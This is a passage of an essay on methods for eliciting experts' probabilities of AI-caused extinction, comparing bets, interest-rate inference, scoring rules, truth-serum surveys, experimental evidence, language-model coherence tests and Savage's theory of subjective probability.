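Another way to avoid worthless prizes is to let the expert choose between two equally bad dangers. Suppose the expert thinks AI will kill everyone by 2100 with probability P, and astronomers have calculated that an asteroid will do so with probability q. The expert can remove one of the two dangers completely and is asked which it should be.

Write S for the value of humanity surviving and D for the value of extinction. If the expert removes the danger from AI, only the asteroid remains, and the choice is worth (1 − q)S + qD. Removing the asteroid is worth (1 − P)S + PD. The expert is indifferent when

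(P − q)(S − D) = 0.

As long as the expert would rather humanity survived, P must equal q. It doesn't matter how bad extinction would be, because both dangers threaten the same loss. An interviewer could vary the asteroid's probability, just as they could vary the number of red balls in the urn. If an expert would remove the danger from AI when the asteroid has a 5% chance of hitting, but would remove the asteroid when it has a 20% chance, they put the probability of extinction from AI between 5% and 20%.

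The method seems to have no standard published form, and it relies on some strong assumptions. The most important is that removing the danger from AI leaves its benefits in place. Suppose the expert misunderstands the question and thinks that the choice is to get rid of advanced AI altogether. They give extinction a value of 0, survival without advanced AI a value of 1, and survival with it a value of 1.1. They are then indifferent when

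1 − q = 1.1 × (1 − P).

For an expert who believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%, q is 1%. If survival with AI were worth 1.2, this expert would keep the AI and remove the asteroid even if the asteroid's probability were close to zero.

The timing of the two disasters also has to match. If the expert expects AI to kill everyone in the 2030s and the asteroid to arrive in the 2090s, people would lose 60 more years of life to AI than to the asteroid. The expert may then choose to remove AI even if they consider it less likely to cause extinction. The two dangers must not affect each other. An advanced AI system might deflect the asteroid, which would lower the asteroid's risk below the astronomers' figure.

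Aversion to unknown odds lowers the probability measured by the urn procedure. Here it raises the result, because it makes people want to remove the danger with unknown odds. For a disaster that leaves the value of money roughly unchanged, an interviewer could use both methods. If this aversion were the only bias, the expert's belief should lie between the two results.

Nobody can really offer an expert a button that removes an asteroid, so the choice has to stay hypothetical. It is also close to asking directly whether AI or the asteroid is more likely to cause extinction. The choice may make people think harder, but it won't give an expert a clear opinion if they don't already have one.

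### Betting on earlier events

Experts can bet normally on events that would come before a catastrophe and leave people alive to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of one such bet, which two groups agreed on in August 2026. One side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. It staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

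At these odds, the break-even probability is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. But explosive growth could make everyone richer, and an extra dollar would then matter less. If it mattered half as much as it would without the boom, the break-even probability would be 33%. MacAskill's side would need a probability of at least 33% to accept, while Moll's side could accept at any probability up to 33%, because it would lose the bet when money mattered less. Utility is still state-dependent here, but much less so than with extinction, and economists can make a reasonable guess at the size of the effect.

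It is harder to get from the growth bet to a probability of extinction. If W is the earlier event and X is extinction, then

P(X) = P(W) × P(X given W) + P(not W) × P(X given not W).

Suppose an expert gives explosive growth a 20% chance and puts the risk of extinction without it at 1%. Their overall probability of extinction is 5.8% if they put the risk with explosive growth at 25%, but only 1.2% if they put it at 2%. A bet on growth can reveal only the 20%. The overall probability depends mostly on the conditional probabilities, which still concern extinction.

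Some bets don't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky can win if the economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but is undecided about whether that would be good or bad, so his side of the bet covers both. Under the terms, Caplan judges whether the change has plausibly happened.

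In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using several early-warning signs together. Each should be strongly linked to the long-run risk but only weakly linked to the others, so that it adds information. In the simplest version, experts choose the signs by judging which ones are linked to the risk. Bets on the signs can then test whether the experts foresee them, but not whether the experts were right about the link.

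People may also be able to influence the events they bet on. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who has a reason to miss a target because he will receive $100 for missing. Employees of an AI company could profit from a bet on a minor AI accident by being careless, or from a bet against one by hiding one that happened.

### Inferring the risk from interest rates

If people expect the world to end soon, they have less reason to save, and they want a higher return for lending money they may never be able to spend. Researchers could therefore use interest rates to estimate the risk people expect without asking them.

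Suppose a lender would accept a real interest rate of r₀ if there were no risk of extinction. If they give extinction a probability of h each year, they will want a rate r such that (1 − h)(1 + r) = 1 + r₀, which makes r approximately r₀ + h. A 10% chance of extinction over 13 years is about 0.8% a year, so real interest rates would be about 0.8 percentage points higher if everyone believed in it. A 5% chance spread over a century would add only 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary market movements.

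Even a large rise would be ambiguous. In a standard economic model, the real rate without a risk of extinction depends on how impatient people are and how fast they expect to get richer:

r ≈ δ + γg + h.

Here δ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, expecting growth to be 0.8 percentage points a year faster raises the rate as much as a 10% chance of extinction over 13 years does. A high rate could therefore mean that people expect AI to make them rich, that they expect it to kill them, or that they think both outcomes are possible. Government borrowing and many other factors also affect the rate.

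A low interest rate is easier to interpret than a high one, because both fears of imminent extinction and hopes of an AI boom should push rates up. It is some evidence that the people with the most money don't strongly expect either. But it is weak evidence of what AI experts think, since few of them have enough money to move the market. Someone who expects extinction also can't easily profit by trading against everyone else, because if they are right, they gain only what they can borrow and spend beforehand.

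An expert's own savings are also weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction before they retire should still see a 90% chance of needing a pension.

### Why scoring rules can't pay out

Forecasting tournaments often reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that lets people maximize their expected earnings by reporting the probability they actually hold. The best known is the Brier score. Under this rule, a forecaster who states a probability of s could receive 1 − (1 − s)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − s² dollars if it doesn't.

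A forecaster who believes 10% and says so expects 91 cents on average. Saying 0% or 20% instead lowers this to 90 cents. In general, the expected payment is highest when the stated probability s equals the forecaster's actual belief P.

For extinction, the formula rewards forecasters for answering 0%, whatever they believe. They can collect only if humanity survives, and they then receive 1 − s² dollars, which is highest when s is 0. If money keeps a fraction k of its value in a catastrophe, the best answer for a forecaster who believes the probability is P is Pk / (Pk + 1 − P), the same figure that the urn procedure produces. A forecaster who believes 10% and has a k of 0.01 again maximizes the expected payoff by answering 0.11%.

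The organiser could pay in advance here too. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability s of extinction receives 2s − s² dollars now and repays 2s dollars if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, their expected gain is 2Ps − s², which is highest when s equals P, the probability they actually believe. Someone who says 10% gets 19 cents now and repays 20 cents later if humanity survives. But interest distorts the answer, as it does in prepaid bets. At a real interest rate of 2% over 13 years, a forecaster who believes 10% would do best to say about 30%. Making the repayment grow at 2% a year would remove this distortion.

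### Rewarding predictions of other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for the event. In the method Karger and colleagues describe, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The organisers can score everyone within days, so forecasters receive their rewards while they can still use them.

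Ideally, forecasters study the question and give their best estimate because they expect careful people on the other team to reach a similar one. This works if everyone expects everyone else to do the same. But a team also earns full marks if both teams settle on the same figure for some other reason. Forecasters who believe the risk is 1% might all say 5%, the answer AI researchers gave in a famous survey, because they expect the other team to use it. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

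They report that forecasters' scores for predicting other forecasters are highly correlated with their scores for predicting real events, at least in the short run. This makes reciprocal scoring a plausible way to identify people who think carefully. It is weaker evidence about extinction, where forecasters have had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

The method also gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. A forecaster who believes 30% but expects the other team's median to be 1% does best by answering 1%. Organisers can ask for both figures, as the 2022 tournament did, but then only the prediction of the median earns the reward.

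Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to reward people's own opinions. Respondents give their own answer and also estimate how many others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate estimates, and further points if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part of the score is

log(actual share / predicted share),

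where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's estimates.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of extinction is at least 10%. If 40% say yes but respondents had predicted 25%, each person who said yes scores log(40/25), or 0.47. Each person who said no scores log(60/75), or −0.22, because 60% gave that answer and respondents had predicted 75%.

This can reward honest answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who is worried about extinction will usually expect more of their colleagues to be worried than an unworried researcher does. They should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common worry is, and so expect a higher score from answering "yes".

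Prelec's argument assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and now differ only because they have learned different things. This assumption is doubtful for AI researchers, who also disagree about how to reason about an unprecedented event. Honesty is also a respondent's best strategy only if the other respondents are honest.

Both methods can pay forecasters long before an extinction, so neither depends on what money would be worth afterwards. But they check answers only against other answers. If most researchers are wrong in the same way about how dangerous AI is, a forecaster can earn a high score by sharing their mistake.

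## What experiments find when the two methods are compared

Economists and psychologists have compared many ways of eliciting probabilities, but few of their experiments isolate the difference between naming a number and choosing a bet. Participants who name a number usually aren't paid for their answers and need only one sentence of instructions, while those who choose bets play for real money and read a page of rules. If the two groups answer differently, the cause could be the choice, the money or the rules.

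Some "choice-based" methods ask participants a direct question instead of having them choose between bets. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, describe two formats for finding a matching probability. In one, participants choose between a bet on an event and a lottery with a stated chance of winning, as in the urn procedure. In the other, they type in a probability and the experimenter uses it to choose for them. A common version of the second format is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, in which a computer draws a chance q at random. Participants who stated a probability below q get a lottery that wins with chance q, and the others get the bet on the event. They are paid as if they had compared the two bets themselves.

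Experiments also differ in what they count as a good answer. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *State of the Art—Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, treat elicitation as a kind of psychological measurement. They review studies of reliability (whether people give the same answer again), internal consistency (whether their answers fit together) and external validity (whether the answers match what happens). A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, someone who answers 5% to every question is reliable, but those answers may not fit together or match what happens.

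### Bets compared with direct answers

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, had people play a simple two-player game and compared an unpaid direct question with five paid methods of eliciting their beliefs about it. The direct question did as well as the paid methods on accuracy and additivity, but the beliefs it elicited were worse predictors of how the participants themselves behaved in the game.

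This gives Savage some support, since he wanted to measure the beliefs that guide what people do. Paid bets might work better in a survey meant to predict which AI researchers will change jobs because of the risk, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer them for estimating how large the risk is. The better predictions of behaviour may also be due to the money, because all five alternatives paid and the direct question didn't. An earlier version of *Belief elicitation* reports no differences among the five, so it seems to have mattered little which one was used.

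*In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2015) reports a more favourable result for matching probabilities. Participants did a perceptual task and a cognitive task, and judged how likely they were to have succeeded. The study measured calibration and also discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. Hollard and colleagues judged matching probabilities the best method overall, ahead of a scoring rule and an unpaid question, although the unpaid question also did well.

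Benoît and colleagues found, however, that people prefer a bet that depends on their own skill to a lottery with the same chance of winning. They estimate that this preference made matching probabilities 18% too high, so a belief of 50% would come out at 59%. AI safety researchers might similarly prefer to bet that no disaster will happen, because their own work helps to win the bet. The urn procedure would then understate the probability they give to a disaster.

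Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017) used participants' choices to infer their beliefs about the temperature in Rotterdam and New York City, which they couldn't influence. The method needs only three measurements and allows for ambiguity aversion. The inferred beliefs were well calibrated, and similar to those from slower and more elaborate choice-based methods. This is good evidence that choices can reveal sensible beliefs about real events, but it isn't evidence that they do so better than a direct question.

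### What payment adds

People might be expected to think harder if they are paid for accuracy, but the usual payment rules offer very little reward for getting a small probability right. Under the BDM mechanism, someone who believes P and states s wins the prize with a chance of

sP + (1 − s²) / 2.

The first term covers draws below s, where the person gets the bet on the event, and the second covers draws above s, where they get the lottery. The total is highest when s equals P, and any other answer lowers the chance of winning by (s − P)² / 2. With a $100 prize, the expected losses are as follows.

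| Belief | Stated probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50 cents |
| 5% | 10% | 13 cents |
| 1% | 5% | 8 cents |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.4 cents |

In the last row, an expert who states ten times the probability they believe loses less than half a cent. An experimenter could make the losses in the last two rows ten times larger by drawing q from between 0% and 10% instead, but the narrow range would also hint at the sort of answer the experimenter expects.

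Experiments with larger probabilities haven't found much benefit from payment either. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared the BDM mechanism and a scoring rule with a flat fee that didn't depend on people's answers. On questions about "induced" probabilities, where the experimenter supplies the information that determines the right answer, average accuracy was the same under all three methods. The flat fee took the least time, and participants had the most trouble understanding the BDM mechanism.

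By contrast, a newer experiment reported in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that both paid methods took more time and effort than an unpaid question and produced larger errors. The scoring rule did worst. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the BDM mechanism but not under the scoring rule. AI researchers would therefore probably cope with the BDM mechanism better than the average participant did.

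Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the wider literature and also concluded that unpaid introspection seems to do about as well as complicated paid methods. They caution against general claims about accuracy, because the kinds of incomplete information vary so much between experiments.

The findings above concern payment for a stated number. Payment may matter more when people make a long series of choices, where inattention more easily leads to mistakes, and it did matter in the Dutch survey of attitudes to unknown odds. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty*, warn that hypothetical decisions can give inaccurate results because little depends on them. They prefer to infer beliefs from experts' routine work decisions, such as a parole board's decisions about whom to release. AI researchers make no comparable series of decisions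 about catastrophes. Companies decide whether to release new models, but those decisions also reflect profit and competition.

### When the payment rule distorts the answer

Both online experiments used the binarized scoring rule, which applies the Brier formula to set a person's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. The best answer is still the person's actual belief. A dislike of risk shouldn't change this, since the only possible results are winning and not winning.

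Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, tested the rule with a probability that participants already knew, so they only had to repeat it to answer honestly. When the researchers explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of the reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

The formula makes this mistake tempting. Someone who believes 20% but says 30% lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point. Their chance rises from 36% to 51% if the event happens and falls only from 96% to 91% if it doesn't, which looks like a good trade to someone who overlooks that, by their own estimate, the event is four times as likely not to happen.

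The temptation to overstate a probability grows as the event becomes less likely. Someone who believes 1% but reports 10% gains 17 points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a carefully explained scoring rule would lead them to report higher probabilities for an unlikely disaster, even if people would survive it and could be paid.

Danz and colleagues got the most truthful answers when they withheld the numerical details of the incentives. But in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, Burfurd and Wilkening (2025) found that leaving out the quiz before the experiment reduced accuracy and led many more participants to give answers at the very ends of the scale. Presenting the instructions and quiz on paper rather than on a screen made no difference. Participants seem to need to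 understand the task, but not the formula that determines their payment. The result also suggests that some answers of 0% to a question about extinction could come from confusion about the task.

Most of these tests use fairly large probabilities. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, has registered a repeat of the experiment by Danz and colleagues that uses predictions about the UK National Lottery, in which players pick 6 numbers out of 59. The chance of matching all six is about 1 in 45 million. If the predictions include such rare outcomes, the study could show whether people also overstate very small probabilities that they could look up.

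### How far the results apply to AI researchers

No published study appears to have used choice-based questions about AI catastrophe with AI researchers. The evidence for or against using them therefore comes from experiments with other people, about other events.

Laboratory experiments mostly recruit students, and online ones recruit members of the public. AI researchers are probably better at arithmetic than either group, but the more important difference is in what they are asked to judge. Participants in an experiment with induced probabilities know the right answer or can work it out, so the experiment tests whether they report it faithfully. An AI researcher's main difficulty is forming an opinion about something that has never happened. A better payment rule might make the researcher more careful, but it wouldn't give them any more evidence about AI.

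Participants in many experiments can also learn from their mistakes, since they find out within minutes whether an event happened. Questions about temperatures are closer to real forecasting, but people have experienced thousands of days of weather.

The finding that seems most likely to apply to surveys about extinction is that people don't need payment to report an opinion honestly, as long as they have no reason to hide it. This is useful because paying for accuracy can't work in those surveys. There is less evidence on choices. Hollard and colleagues' result favours them, but it concerns people's confidence in their own performance, and Benoît and colleagues found that matching probabilities exaggerates that kind of belief.

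A direct test would be fairly easy to add to an existing survey. Researchers could take a disaster that most people would survive, such as one that kills a million people by 2040, and randomly assign half the respondents to give a percentage and the other half to compare the disaster with draws from urns. Neither group would be paid for its answers, and the instructions would be about equally long, so only the form of the question would differ. With 1,300 respondents, roughly as many as answered the general extinction question in 2023, the test could reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the share who put the risk at 10% or more. Asking the same people again a month later would show which method gives more stable answers, though not which answers are closer to the truth.

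Until someone runs such a test, using both methods on the same expert may be the most practical option. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, suggest using a few bets to check a direct answer. An expert who says 5% could choose between betting on the disaster and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls out of 1,000, then choose again with 100 red balls in the urn. Someone who believes 5% should bet on the disaster the first time and on the urn the second. If they don't, at least one of their answers needs another look.

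### Language models as a test bed

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, each time in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They can therefore change one detail of the question and measure its effect far more precisely than they could with a few hundred experts. The results apply to models and can only suggest what might be worth testing on people.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. They calculated the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. Buying the two narrow bets and selling the wide one, with a third of a dollar on each, guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. By the same measure, the imaginary expert who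 gave 6%, 3% and 5% loses about 1.3 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the way they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence nearly vanished when all 14 questions about a stock appeared together. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Adding a news headline about the company increased it too, as did a remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. One of the largest increases came from a note in which the person asking admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of 70%. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly,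 because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. The model was therefore reliable, in Wallsten and Budescu's terms, but not internally consistent.

It would be worth testing whether AI researchers also contradict themselves less when they see related questions together, though consistency alone wouldn't make their answers more accurate.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, compared models' stated probabilities with their choices. Six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, judged 200 cases drawn from 20 datasets. In one case, a student had passed none of nine courses, and the model estimated the chance that the student would drop out. In a new session, the model saw the same facts along with a decision about whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to support a student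 who then dropped out would cost 1,000. Offering support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

The choice should therefore show whether the model's probability is above or below 9.1%. But when the models gave short answers without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. The costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain, although the evidence hadn't changed.

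Three of the larger models contradicted themselves much less often when they reasoned step by step, in only 5% to 8% of cases. Yamin and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which the strongest models were fairly coherent. Training the small models on worked examples reduced both problems. But when the trained models gave short answers about unfamiliar kinds of decisions, 16% to 43% of their choices were still inconsistent with their stated probabilities.

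The small models' choices often reflected trouble weighing the costs, so those choices are an unreliable measure of what the models believed. People weighing unequal costs may make similar mistakes. The urn procedure makes such mistakes less likely because both bets offer the same prize.

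## Whether an incoherent expert has a probability to report

Anyone who elicits a probability assumes that the expert has one. Savage's theorem supports this assumption, but only for people whose preferences satisfy all of his postulates, and real experts violate them. They contradict themselves, they often prefer known odds to unknown ones, and over a wide range of bets they may have no preference. A critic can therefore argue that a survey question about extinction has nothing to measure, and that "5%" is only what people write when they have to give a number.

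### What a contradiction does to Savage's theorem

The expert in the earlier example gives 6% for a disaster through loss of control, 3% for one through misuse and 5% for either. This expert values the two separate $100 tickets at $9 together and the single ticket on "either" at $5. They would rather have the pair than $7, and would rather have $7 than the single ticket. In Savage's theory, an option is defined only by what it pays in each possible case. The pair and the single ticket pay the same in every case, so the theory treats them as one option, and the expert both prefers that option to $7 and prefers $7 to it.

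These choices violate Savage's first postulate, P1, which requires a person to rank all options in a single order, with ties allowed. No probability can fit all the choices of an expert who violates P1. A probability above 7% would explain the first choice, but only one below 7% would explain the second. An interviewer can still write down a number, but it will fit only some of the expert's choices.

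The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* notes that Savage's postulates together guarantee that probabilities and utilities can describe a person's choices, but that only some of them are necessary for this. P6′, which Savage justified with long runs of coin tosses, isn't necessary. Someone who breaks it may still have probabilities, although more than one set of numbers might then fit their choices. The critic therefore has to show that experts break a necessary postulate. Someone who gives contradictory prices does break one, as does someone who makes the choices that Ellsberg described.

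### Shafer's argument that questions create the answer

In *Weighing Evidence* (1983), the statistician Glenn Shafer and the psychologist Amos Tversky doubt that people have well-formed beliefs for an interviewer to find. They accept that people come to a question with some beliefs, but think that working out a probability gives those beliefs structure they lacked and replaces some of them. They therefore prefer to talk about constructing probabilities rather than eliciting them.

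One of their examples is a 1,650-yard swimming race. After 1,000 yards, a swimmer called Curt is half a lap ahead and going much faster than his supporters have ever seen him go. They have no ready-made probability that he will win. They can build one by asking how likely he is to keep up the pace, slow down or collapse, and how likely he is to win in each case. Different supporters might break the problem down differently and get different probabilities, none of which existed before they started.

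Since the late 1960s, when Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began testing people with simple bets, psychologists have also found that two ways of asking can produce opposite preferences. In one experiment, students chose between a job with a $31,500 salary and 15 days of holiday and a job with $36,500 and 5 days. Later they saw the first job again and named the salary at which a job with 5 days would be equally attractive. Most chose the job with the higher salary, but then named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday. Choosing between bets differs from naming a probability in a similar way, so these methods could also produce different opinions.

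Savage's defenders often reply that such findings are irrelevant, because his theory is about how people should choose. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that they are relevant, because Savage's case for the theory relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. For example, people can make their preferences consistent only if they already have some. If the questions create those preferences, different questions might have led the same person to different but equally consistent ones.

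Savage thought that people have to reduce a decision to a small number of possibilities before they can analyse it, and he admitted that he couldn't state rules for choosing them. An AI researcher might be asked to compare a bet on a draw from an urn with a bet on "a disaster that kills a million people". Listing engineered diseases, attacks on power grids and wars separately could bring to mind dangers that the researcher had overlooked and so change the answer.

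Shafer views an analysis that uses probabilities as an argument by analogy, which may or may not be convincing. It compares the real decision with that of a gambler who knows the odds in a game of chance. A forecaster who has seen thousands of similar days has good reason to treat tomorrow's rain like a draw from an urn. The comparison is much weaker for an AI catastrophe, because no one can list all the ways it might happen.

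### Savage's reply: a standard for correcting oneself

Savage agreed that people break his postulates, and he thought they were a crude description of behaviour, useful only within limits. He mainly used them to check his own decisions for consistency, as people use logic to check their beliefs. Logic also fails as a description of how people think. If people believed everything that followed from their beliefs, anyone who accepted the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi. But people don't treat their mistakes in logic as a reason to reject it.

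He reported that when he noticed he preferred one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs. When he compared the three preferences, he found it easy to reverse one of them, and concluded that at least one had not been a real preference.

Leonard Savage's most famous correction followed a 1952 meeting in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. The choices can be described using a lottery with 100 tickets.

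| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people, including Savage at first, prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because D offers five times as much money with only a slightly lower chance of winning. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Savage's sure-thing principle requires people to ignore cases in which both options have the same result, and without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. After thinking it through, Savage changed his second choice to C and decided that he had corrected an error.

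A person who makes these choices can still have probabilities, since someone who chooses A and D can know that each ticket has a 1% chance. They break a postulate in how they use those chances, so this is less of a problem for elicitation than Ellsberg's urns, where the choices conflict with any single set of probabilities.

Savage's reply depends on whether other people would correct themselves as he did. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments against their own answers to problems like these, and most still broke the sure-thing principle afterwards. In a later experiment at the University of Osnabrück, 147 people made similar choices for real money, and 87 of them followed the principle. Each person then read an argument against their own choices and chose again. This time 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle followed it, but 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it,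 so the number following it only changed from 87 to 86.

Savage's argument persuaded a somewhat larger share of its readers than Allais's did. Still, many people seem to have had no firm opinion and to have accepted whichever argument they had just read. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained results more favourable to Savage in 2022. When they presented the principle as a general rule, 83% of participants wanted their choices to follow it, though three quarters of those people then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had broken the rule changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule and the rest left the conflict in place.

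Savage's own change of mind also doesn't support the idea that researchers can identify and correct mistakes in other people's choices, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) argue. Savage would probably have agreed. He imagined someone telling him that they broke the postulates because they liked to, and he didn't see how he could refute them.

Savage's theory also doesn't determine which answer to change. In one of his examples, a person thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion gives these events probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, so the two opinions conflict. Most people would keep the first because they feel surer of it. Savage regretted that he couldn't make this notion of "sure" precise.

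An AI researcher has nothing as firm as the symmetry of a coin to rely on. If they give 6%, 3% and 5%, they can see that at least one answer has to change, but they may feel equally unsure of all three. Savage's reply therefore shows how an expert could reach a probability by reflecting, but it doesn't show that someone who filled in a survey in a few minutes already had one. He and Shafer are closer on this point than they seem, and differ mainly over whether the expert's existing opinions are firm enough to guide the correction.

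### A noisy reading of a real belief

A defender of subjective probability can treat an expert's contradictory answers as inaccurate measurements of a coherent belief. Similarly, a surveyor whose angles for a triangular field add up to 181 degrees blames the instrument rather than concluding that the field has no shape. Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown used this idea to build a statistical model for correcting incoherent estimates.

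In its simplest form, the idea is that

answer = belief + effect of the question + random error.

For small probabilities, it makes sense to measure all of these in orders of magnitude, so that an error multiplies or divides the probability. The random errors should then cancel out over many answers from the expert. The effect of a question doesn't cancel out, but a researcher who knows its size can subtract it, as with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

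Savage's theorem doesn't rule this out. It connects probabilities with choices, and many different inner states could lie behind the same choices. The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave an example in which someone's degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. A probability p then corresponds to a degree of belief of

b = 9p + 1,

and a suitably adjusted rule for weighing options leads to exactly the same choices. So even a perfectly consistent expert's choices don't prove that they have the number 5% in mind. By the same reasoning, an inconsistent expert's choices don't prove that they have no belief.

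The comparison with the surveyor is weak in one respect, because a question about AI may change the belief it is supposed to measure, whereas another surveyor can measure the same field again with a better instrument. Shafer and Tversky also compare probability judgements with land surveys, but they point out that people can test a surveying method on land whose dimensions they know. Since this often isn't possible with probability judgements, Shafer and Tversky would judge a method mainly by how convincing its reasoning is.

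Inconsistent answers can be treated as imprecise measurements of an expert's belief only if that belief stays about the same when the questions change. The inconsistency alone can't show whether it does. An expert with a settled belief of 5% who answers carelessly could give 6%, 3% and 5%, but so could an expert who makes up a new figure each time.

### How incoherent an expert is

In the basic theory, coherence is all or nothing, but some contradictions are clearly worse than others. An expert whose three answers are one percentage point away from being consistent seems close to having a coherent set of probabilities. Staffel (2015) compares several ways to define this closeness precisely in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*.

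Zynda proposed looking for parts of a person's opinions that are coherent by themselves. For example, 6% for loss of control is compatible with 3% for misuse, and 3% for misuse is compatible with 5% for either. The only pair that conflicts is 6% for loss of control and 5% for either, so an interviewer might keep most of an expert's opinions and question the rest. Another approach is to find the nearest coherent set of probabilities and measure how far it is from the expert's answers. For 6%, 3% and 5%, the smallest total change that makes them consistent is four percentage points.

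Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured incoherence by the loss that a Dutch book guarantees. A bookmaker can double this loss by doubling all the bets, so they divided the loss by the amount at stake, which can be measured in several ways. With three $100 tickets, the expert loses $4 for certain. That is 1.3% of the $300 face value, 3.8% of the $104 that the expert could lose on the three bets taken separately, or 2% of the $196 that the bookmaker could lose on them. Staffel argues that one Dutch book measure and a corresponding measure of distance are especially suitable for judging a person's opinions as a whole.

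These measures can be misleading about rare events, however. The following table shows what would happen if one person gave each set of answers.

| Answers | Sure loss per $100 of tickets | Size of the contradiction as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% for the same event | $5.00 | 1.2 |
| 5% and 1 in 15 million for the same event | $2.50 | 750,000 |
| 6%, 3% and 5% for "either" | $1.33 | 1.8 |

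The second person appears half as incoherent as the first, even though the first is only a little unsure and the second has given answers that would justify completely different policies. Dividing the measure of incoherence by what either side could lose still ranks the second person as less incoherent.

Konek (2022), *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that the size of a possible Dutch book is a poor measure of how well someone's probabilities guide their actions, and proposes using proper scoring rules instead. The Brier and logarithmic rules both reward honest answers, but the choice between them matters a lot when probabilities are small. If the event happens, the Brier rule gives a penalty of 0.90 to someone who said 5% and 1.00 to someone who said 1 in 15 million, while the logarithmic rule gives penalties of 3.0 and 16.5.

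Incoherence comes in degrees, so an expert whose answers about ordinary probabilities contradict each other only modestly can still have an approximate probability to report. But an expert can be nearly coherent by the usual measures and still have no useful opinion about whether the risk of extinction is one in twenty or one in a million.

### A range instead of a single number

Experts may have beliefs that are inexact. Patrick Suppes observes in *The Measurement of Belief* that the theories of Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and their successors almost always lead to one exact set of probabilities. He explores ways of measuring belief that leave it inexact.

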